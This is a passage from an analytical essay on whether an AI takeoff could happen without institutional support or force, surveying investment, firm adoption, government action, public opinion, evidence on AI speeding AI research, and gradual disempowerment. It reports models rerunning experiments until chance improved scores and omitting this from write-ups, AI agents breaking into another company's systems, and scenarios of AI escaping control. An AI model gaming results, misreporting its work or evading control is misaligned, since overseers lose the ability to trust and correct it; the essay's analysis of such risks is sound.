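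Elasticity may also be higher in the long run than Demirer and colleagues could measure. The bank in Dubach's example has a fixed budget this year, but by next year someone may have built an agent that calls a model hundreds of times to do a job nobody would have attempted at the old price. But Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by only 1.65% in October, which would be about 22% a year if it continued. That would be fast growth for most industries, but it is much too slow for companies that have promised $3 trillion.

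If Quiggin is right, investors could halt a takeoff even if nobody opposed AI. Laboratories would struggle to pay for their next training runs, much as American utilities stopped ordering reactors when they had too many power stations. But the existing chips would still work and would be cheap. After the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, new owners bought optical cables for a fraction of what they had cost to lay. A government that wanted its own AI project could buy data centres at a similar discount.

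### Firms that use AI

Estimates of how many American firms use AI vary widely. Kharazian found that 56.8% of Ramp's business customers paid for it in October 2026. Malik (2025) found in *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America* that only about 7% of firms in Census Bureau surveys were using it in the spring of 2025. Over the whole survey period, which began in September 2023, the average was 15.6% in the information industry and 1.4% in construction. In November 2025 The Economist used the same surveys to estimate that firms employing 11% of the workforce were using AI, down a percentage point.

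The Census figures are old for such a fast-moving technology. The survey question covers only AI used to produce goods or services in the past two weeks, so a builder whose office manager drafts letters with a chatbot might answer no. Ramp counts any business that pays for AI, even if nobody there uses it, and its customers are not a random sample of American businesses.

Spending is a better guide to how much firms depend on AI. The median firm in Ramp's data pays $16.32 per employee per month, or $816 a month for a company of 50 people, which could cancel without much trouble. Among the top 1% of spenders, the median is $10,200 per employee per month, or $510,000 a month for a company of the same size. A firm that pays that much has probably reorganised its work around AI.

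These heavy spenders provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from businesses in Ramp's data. Many of them are technology and finance companies backed by venture capital, so their support depends partly on investors' support. If investors lost confidence in AI, many start-ups would have less money to spend on it, and the laboratories would lose capital and customers at the same time.

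Most of the spending also comes from engineering teams, which accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Customer service grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, but this growth may not bring in as much money because answering routine questions does not require the most expensive models.

Many other firms have tried AI without coming to need it. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) cites a 2025 study from MIT's Project NANDA, which found that about 95% of companies' trial projects with generative AI had no measurable effect on profit. Costa blames the organisations rather than the models. A project has to pass through six stages: choosing a model, connecting it to company data, setting up oversight, redesigning the work, getting staff to use it and making money from that use. If 60% of projects got through each stage, fewer than 5% would get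 through all six. Costa works for a company that sells help with such projects, and the NANDA study predates the models of 2026. But the stages help to identify when a firm starts to depend on AI. A firm can go back to its old methods if it stops before redesigning the work, but by the time it has completed all six stages, it may have no staff left who remember how the work used to be done.

Even firms that depend on AI need not rely on a particular laboratory. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms concentrated their use on one model at a time, but the leading models and their makers changed often. A regulator could probably close one laboratory without much harm to its customers, who would move to another within weeks. A general halt to AI would require closing all of them, which would be far more disruptive.

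### Governments

The American government has bought AI for its armed forces on a large scale. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and that December it opened an AI service to about three million military and civilian staff. The contracts are small relative to a defence budget of nearly a trillion dollars, and giving staff access to AI is weaker evidence of support than staff using it.

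On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He gave the military six months to phase them out. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. A federal judge blocked the order in March. The government was willing to drop a supplier but showed no interest in giving up AI, and even changing suppliers needed a long transition.

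Cyber defence gives governments a reason to want each new model. In an interview in the newsletter Faster, Please!, the policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk says that Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability that Anthropic announced in April 2026, alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. He thinks operators of power, water, banking and telephone networks in every country now want the best AI available to protect themselves. A power company cannot safely rely on an old model when attackers have newer ones, so it depends on AI that keeps improving. It would depend less on new models if a halt in AI development also applied to attackers, but no power company could be confident that it did.

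Governments have also become more worried. On November 23, 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a British law on AI. Neither proposal would stop development, and the largest computing centres are mostly in countries that Britain and the UN cannot command.

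The United States and China could stop most frontier development if they acted together. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, AI should always remain under human control. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this promise. The meeting makes a joint halt slightly easier to imagine, but neither government has said it wants one, and the American chip controls suggest that each would rather slow the other down.

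Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida had done so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press. California sued on November 16 over the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

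Such lawsuits can force a company to redesign its products or pay damages, but they are unlikely to end an industry. In 1998 the big American cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, and they kept selling cigarettes. A court could order OpenAI to withdraw a product, as a court closed Napster, but OpenAI's competitors could still offer theirs. The suits would do more to slow a takeoff if they made companies liable for what their AI does in internal tests, because laboratories would then have to be more careful before releasing anything.

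### The public

More than a billion people use AI, yet many are uneasy about it. In a Pew Research Center survey published in September 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about its growing role in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey that year, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. People often use things they dislike, so widespread use doesn't prove that they support AI. Wanting rules also doesn't mean they want development to stop.

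Most users would lose little if chatbots disappeared. They could search the web, ask a colleague or write their own letters, as they did a few years ago. Some would lose more, such as blind people who rely on AI to describe photographs. Many people also own shares in the big technology companies through their pensions, so a halt to AI could cost them part of their savings, even if they never use it.

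Opposition to AI is strongest where it needs land and electricity. By August 2026, 75% of Americans opposed building data centres in their area, according to a poll by the news site Heatmap that Faster, Please! cites. Some local governments had imposed moratoria on construction, which lawsuits were challenging as unconstitutional. Data centres had become an issue in the race for governor of Wisconsin, and voters elsewhere were trying to remove officials who had approved them.

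When a local government refuses a data centre, the developer usually builds it elsewhere. The United States has roughly 3,100 counties, so if nine out of ten refused, about 310 would remain, though fewer would have enough spare electricity. Opponents could stop construction only if they persuaded state governments or Congress to block it, or if so many places refused that the remaining sites became too expensive.

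James Pethokoukis, who writes Faster, Please!, compares this hostility to the campaign against nuclear power. He expects it to make data centres slower and more expensive to build, but not to stop them while investors see a good return, since poor economics hurt nuclear power as much as the loss of public support. The comparison is sound, but it makes Quiggin's argument more important, because local opposition that a profitable industry could withstand could shut down one that was already losing money.

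Employees of frontier laboratories are a much smaller group with more direct power. Fedasiuk mentions a letter on the pace of AI development that 1,300 of them signed in 2026. If many of the signers resigned, their employers would find it hard to replace them, though losing them would matter less as AI takes over more of the research.

### Tolerance, support or entrenchment

Investors' support for AI is deep enough to have survived a year of doubts about revenue, but it isn't entrenched, because most of them could leave once they stopped expecting a profit. The five companies with $3 trillion of commitments have contracts that give them a reason to keep the industry going even if they regret signing, but those contracts don't oblige them to pay for ever better models.

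Most firms that use AI only tolerate it. They pay a few dollars per employee and could stop next month. Software companies are the main exception, and AI is probably already close to entrenched at the ones that use it most. These few companies supply most of the AI laboratories' business revenue and would object loudly to a shutdown.

The American and Chinese governments support AI, mainly because each fears what the other would do with a lead. That support could survive a bad accident, because each would still fear the other. It could end quickly if both came to fear AI more than each other and each could check that the other had stopped. Both governments could apparently still function without AI, although cyber defence may soon change that. Britain and other countries without large frontier laboratories would lose less from a halt, but they also have less power to impose one.

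The public tolerates AI services but opposes having AI data centres nearby. Most people could give up AI, and many would vote for stricter rules, but they do not yet require candidates to support a general halt in order to win their vote.

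## Whether a takeoff could happen without either condition

In late 2026 an army could still shut down any AI laboratory, and most firms and most of the public merely tolerate AI. A takeoff under these conditions would refute the claim that AI needs either deadly force or deep support. It might happen quickly, inside a few laboratories before governments had decided anything, or slowly, through millions of ordinary decisions that nobody saw as choices about who controls the future.

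### A takeoff inside the laboratories

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, explains how the fast version would work. It measures AI research effort by the number of human researchers who could make the same contribution. Each year, the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold, and better software lets the same computing power run about ten times as many copies of an equally able model. Together these multiply AI research effort by about 25 each year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. Once AI effort matches human effort, the total would grow far faster than it ever has.

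Growth in computing power will eventually slow. Progress would then depend on a software feedback loop, in which AI finds better algorithms, which produce better AI researchers on the same chips. The loop keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the efficiency of the software. If one generation of AI researchers makes the next twice as good, but that next generation manages only a 1.5-fold improvement, progress soon fades. The odds of accelerating progress are roughly even, according to the essay.

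A simple model shows how much depends on this. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency takes

2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times more efficient, then take 20 months if r is 2, five years if r is 1 and 12 years if r is 0.8. Governments could pass and revise several laws in 12 years, but 20 months might not be enough for one.

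The essay illustrates the strain on institutions by compressing the past century into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum. People would not think any faster, so it would be much as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

During this stage the laboratory's AI would need no weapons and no public approval, which makes it the strongest counterexample to the claim. But the essay's main forecast, a century of technological progress in a decade, assumes that society does not use its veto, because it applies to a path on which people keep expanding AI "without collectively agreeing to slow down". In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) finds a stronger assumption in Ishizaki and Sugiyama's mathematical model of self-improving AI, namely that nothing from outside disrupts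 the process except limited resources. Neither work shows that a takeoff could survive a determined attempt to stop it, so the laboratory counterexample depends on nobody making such an attempt in time.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the staff concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. On those figures, Anthropic without AI would be improving its models at about 1.2 times its previous pace.

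The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the test results, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

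Anthropic's safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, and calculates that superintelligence would be less than a year away if the acceleration kept compounding. However, one doubling of the pace is weak evidence that another will follow.

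In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. The acceleration becomes clear only with data on models that Anthropic has not released. A regulator without such data would probably notice a takeoff inside a laboratory late.

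METR's public tests also show rapid progress. They measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. If that pace continued, models would handle a month's work in nine or ten months and a year's work in just under two years.

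The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the estimated date when AI reaches a given horizon by just over four months.

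### Research that AI still does badly

A computer can check the answers to many of these tasks, but it can't check whether a research question is promising. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

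*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could carry out a whole research project. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training method, and compared their work with a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. Neither AI had seen the human method. Each could use 3,000 hours of computing on an AI chip, but had no internet access.

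On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, mostly by borrowing from older methods. Its version also made training much slower, and after Epoch corrected for that, the figure was 15%. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, although they had written in their working notes that this would inflate the results. Sol left the repeats out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

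Two newer models did better, probably because they had read about the human method in their training data, but they still did not match it. The difficulty therefore lay both in having the idea and in carrying it out. One task is a small sample, though, and a laboratory can give its models vastly more computing power than Epoch did. Owen and Bye also expect models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

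Epoch's tests of its own office work, including graphic design and planning research projects, suggest the same. The best models scored 65% on average in October (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The following month, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 also fell short of Epoch's standard for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...?*).

These results don't contradict METR's estimate, because an assistant that writes code quickly but needs supervision can double a team's speed without being able to replace the team.

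### People as the bottleneck

Arvind Narayanan's general objection to forecasts of rapid change is that automating tasks leaves human bottlenecks. Even if AI writes the code in an hour, the project still has to wait for someone to decide what to build or check whether the result is genuine. For example, somebody had to read Epoch's misleading write-ups sceptically.

A formula from computer engineering, known as Amdahl's law, shows how tight such a bottleneck can be. If AI takes over a share f of the work and does it k times faster, while people do the rest at their old speed, then

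overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/k)

If AI does 80% of the work 20 times faster, the whole project goes about four times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the project would go only five times faster. METR found a doubling of the pace at Anthropic, which would require AI to do only about 56% of the work at ten times human speed.

The same formula shows how the bottleneck could disappear. As AI's share rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%, the maximum speed-up rises from 5 times to 10, 20 and 100 times. Progress could therefore seem manageable for years and then accelerate sharply as AI took over the last few jobs, so a long manageable period would not show that the bottleneck is permanent.

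If a laboratory needs 200 senior researchers to choose its experiments, those researchers can stop the takeoff by refusing to work. The laboratory therefore needs their support until AI can choose the experiments too, but this is much narrower than needing the support of society's major institutions.

### Diminishing returns

If good ideas get harder to find, as Thorstad argues, the loop might soon slow down even without people in the way. The pattern appears in farming, as it does in drugs and chips. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in yields per acre fell by 15%.

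Thorstad also points out that a singularity needs a lot of growth, since its defenders usually imagine machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. Intelligence growing by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and intelligence doubling every two years would still take 20 years. He thinks such an extraordinary forecast needs correspondingly strong evidence.

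The Forethought essay uses a model in which ideas get harder to find and researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's efforts. Under those assumptions, a century of progress in a decade would still require research effort to grow only about 600-fold, or to roughly double every year. The essay projects that effort will grow fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers, even without a software feedback loop.

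However, that fivefold growth assumes that the computing power used to run AI doubles every year. Without a feedback loop, the takeoff would need many more chips and power stations, which governments could refuse to allow. Diminishing returns therefore make a takeoff easier to stop, because they make it depend on outside resources.

The evidence from Anthropic weakens Thorstad's objection but does not answer it. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three stages: more capable models supply more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. Davidson thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. The second remains doubtful because research also needs experiments, and experiments need chips. A doubling of the pace rules out the view that a shortage of chips would cancel the benefit of extra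 labour from the start, but the shortage could still limit that benefit later. Davidson now expects AI to automate its own research sooner, but calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that the best sceptical arguments show at most that the change will be slower and less complete, not that AI is heading somewhere else. But a delay could determine whether society is able to veto a takeoff. If diminishing returns stretched a takeoff from 20 months to 12 years, legislators, courts and voters would have time to intervene.

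### Models that stay inside the company

A laboratory takeoff would probably produce models that the public never saw, and there are already signs of this. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports that many employees doubt their companies can safely release their strongest models. These models are far more capable than the public ones and have been hard to control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

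When a company keeps a dangerous model internal, outsiders lose many of their usual chances to object, because customers don't have to buy it, hospitals don't have to approve it and journalists can't test it. The company can still use the model to help design the next one. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

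Mills's sources are anonymous and cannot show that a takeoff has begun. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Those models are four months older than the ones in Mills's story, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

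### Whether a few backers count as support

The usual reply to the laboratory counterexample is that every laboratory depends on investors, chipmakers, an electricity supplier and a government that lets it operate. Any of them could end the project, so on this view, if it continues, they must be supporting it, and their support counts as institutional support even if it is narrow.

The reply applies well to investors. Anthropic warned of dramatic acceleration in the documents for its record-breaking share sale. Some buyers may not have read the warning or believed it, but Anthropic had disclosed that AI might soon be driving its progress, and it had no trouble raising money.

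An electricity supplier is a much weaker example of institutional support. It sells power to a computing centre as it would to a steelworks, under a contract that may not let it object to what the customer does. It could physically cut off the power, but selling it does not amount to endorsing superintelligence.

The American government falls somewhere between the two. It buys AI for its armed forces and wants to stay ahead of China, so it does support the laboratories. But it has never had to decide whether to allow a system that could escape its control. Suppose that the president would order a shutdown on learning that a laboratory's AI had begun to improve itself without human help, but the news arrives three months too late. The government could and would have stopped the takeoff if it had known in time. If that can happen, the claim does not hold in every case.

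A defender can answer that the takeoff isn't finished at that point, because an extremely capable model on a company's computers has not yet transformed the economy or taken control from anyone. One of the two conditions would still have to hold before it could do either.

This answer preserves much of the claim but makes it less useful to forecasters. The AI could help meet the remaining condition by designing weapons, running a lobbying campaign or making itself indispensable to a frightened government. A forecaster who waited for signs of force or deep support might see neither until the last few weeks, when responding would be hardest because the AI would already be better at planning than the people trying to stop it.

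### Gradual disempowerment

A slow takeoff could avoid both conditions in another way. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and his colleagues argued that people could lose control of society without any AI seizing it. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have reasons to look after people, but those reasons weaken as AI takes over the work. In Jedlička's summary, people lose their jobs and their role in economic decisions, AI-made material comes to dominate culture, and the state becomes an efficient bureaucracy that citizens can no longer influence. Institutions stop serving human interests, and eventually nobody can reverse the change.

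Competition can produce this outcome even if everyone dislikes it. Suppose ten firms each decide whether to replace their staff with AI. A firm that does gains 3 units, but it also harms each of the ten, including itself, by 1 unit, because dismissed workers buy less and pay less tax. Adopting AI therefore leaves a firm 2 units better off, whatever the others do. But if all ten adopt it, each gains 3 units and loses 10, which leaves it 7 units worse off than if none had.

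Whether this counts as deep support depends on what each firm is supporting. Each firm's support for its own use of AI is deep, since it would keep using AI after a bad accident as long as its rivals did. But the firms oppose the result of all ten using it. If offered an enforceable agreement to stop, all of them would sign, because each would go from losing 7 to losing nothing.

Such an offer is therefore a better test of deep support than watching what firms do alone. An institution deeply supports a takeoff if it would refuse to halt even when its rivals would verifiably halt too. By this test the ten firms don't support one, and they can't overpower anyone either. If they never reach an agreement, they end up with a takeoff that none of them wanted, and neither condition explains it.

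Such traps are not always permanent. The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out, which made free-riding less attractive. But substitutes for those chemicals were also becoming available, whereas an army or a bank might find nothing to replace AI at a similar price.

Dependence would probably grow during a gradual takeoff as well. If each firm dismissed its last experienced staff in the fifth year, stopping might cost it 20 from then on, and it would reject the agreement it would have signed in the first year. AI would then be entrenched, which satisfies the support condition. The gradual counterexample is strongest early on, when people could still stop at little cost and fail to do so only because nobody can organise it.

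### Whether people would put up with it

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks such a smooth decline is unlikely. His August 2026 paper criticises gradual scenarios for describing social systems in detail while leaving out most of what people do when they feel threatened. In these scenarios, each change makes the next one worse and nothing counteracts them. He argues that people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight over it.

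The paper describes several ways this could change the outcome. Workers who lost their jobs might form movements against AI, while people whose income depended on it formed a rival bloc. Europe, China and the United States would probably regulate AI differently, so decline in one country would not necessarily spread to the others. Some people would grow attached to AI companions and defend them. Others would resent a machine telling them what to do, a reaction that psychologists have studied for decades.

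Jedlička also distinguishes a technological singularity from what he calls a social singularity, a sudden break in society caused by the expectation that the technological one is near. The social break could come first and prevent the technology from arriving, in which case a prediction of runaway AI would prove false because enough people believed it and acted on it.

This correction is useful, but the history Jedlička cites is not very encouraging for opponents of AI. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. He acknowledges that the direct effects were often short-lived. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the textile workers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Mechanisation continued because the state took the owners' side, which fits the claim that a technology people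 resist needs institutional support or force.

Resistance is also very hard to predict. Jedlička cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who showed in 1978 how a small difference can decide whether a crowd acts. In a hypothetical crowd of 100, one person will protest alone, another will join once one person is protesting, another once two are, and so on up to 99. The first protester sets off the second, and soon all 100 are protesting. If the person who needed one companion needs two instead, only the first person protests, even though the two crowds hold almost identical opinions. Polls showing widespread unease about AI could therefore be followed by an uprising or by no action.

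Jedlička does not estimate how likely a revolt is, and he accepts that society could follow the gradual path for a long time before anything interrupted it. He notes that Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. If they are right, the gradual path ends with a state that can physically overpower its opponents. The deadliness condition would then hold, but only after people had lost most of their influence by other means.

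### An empty claim or a false one

A defender of the original claim could answer all of these cases by counting any failure to stop AI as support. By that definition, the electricity company supported the laboratory by selling it power, the uninformed president by doing nothing, and the ten firms by failing to agree.

If "support" includes merely not being stopped, no event could contradict the claim that a takeoff requires institutional support, so the claim would predict nothing. AI already has this kind of support, because it is running today and nobody has stopped it. That would be equally true if the world were heading for a takeoff or if governments were going to ban AI next year, so it gives a forecaster no reason to raise or lower the odds of either.

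If deep support is defined strictly, the claim does predict something, but it has exceptions. An institution deeply supports AI only if it would keep AI going even when it knew the danger and could stop safely along with its rivals. The president who learned too late does not meet that standard, and neither do the ten firms. A takeoff could therefore happen without deep support because institutions were ignorant or divided.

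Adding institutional failure as a third route to a takeoff makes the list of possibilities more complete. It would be as empty as the wide definition if "failure" were only a name for whatever happened, but its main parts are measurable. Let N be the time institutions take to notice a takeoff, D the time they take to decide, and E the time they need to enforce the decision. A takeoff of length T escapes them if

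T < N + D + E

The takeoff in the earlier model lasts 20 months. If governments notice it after six months, then need 12 more to pass a law and three to enforce it, they finish in month 21, a month too late. If they notice after one month, they finish in month 16, four months before the takeoff ends. In the ten-firm case, everyone can see the problem from the start, but D may have no limit because nobody will act until the others do.

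Some of these delays could be shorter. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments agree in advance which events should make them reassess their plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. They consider AI's effect on AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains, and think the laboratories are best placed to track it. But if only one laboratory published such figures, it might attract regulation that its rivals escaped, so they suggest common standards for measuring and sharing them. METR's study of Anthropic is a partial step in that direction, because its conclusion is public but most of the strongest evidence is still secret.
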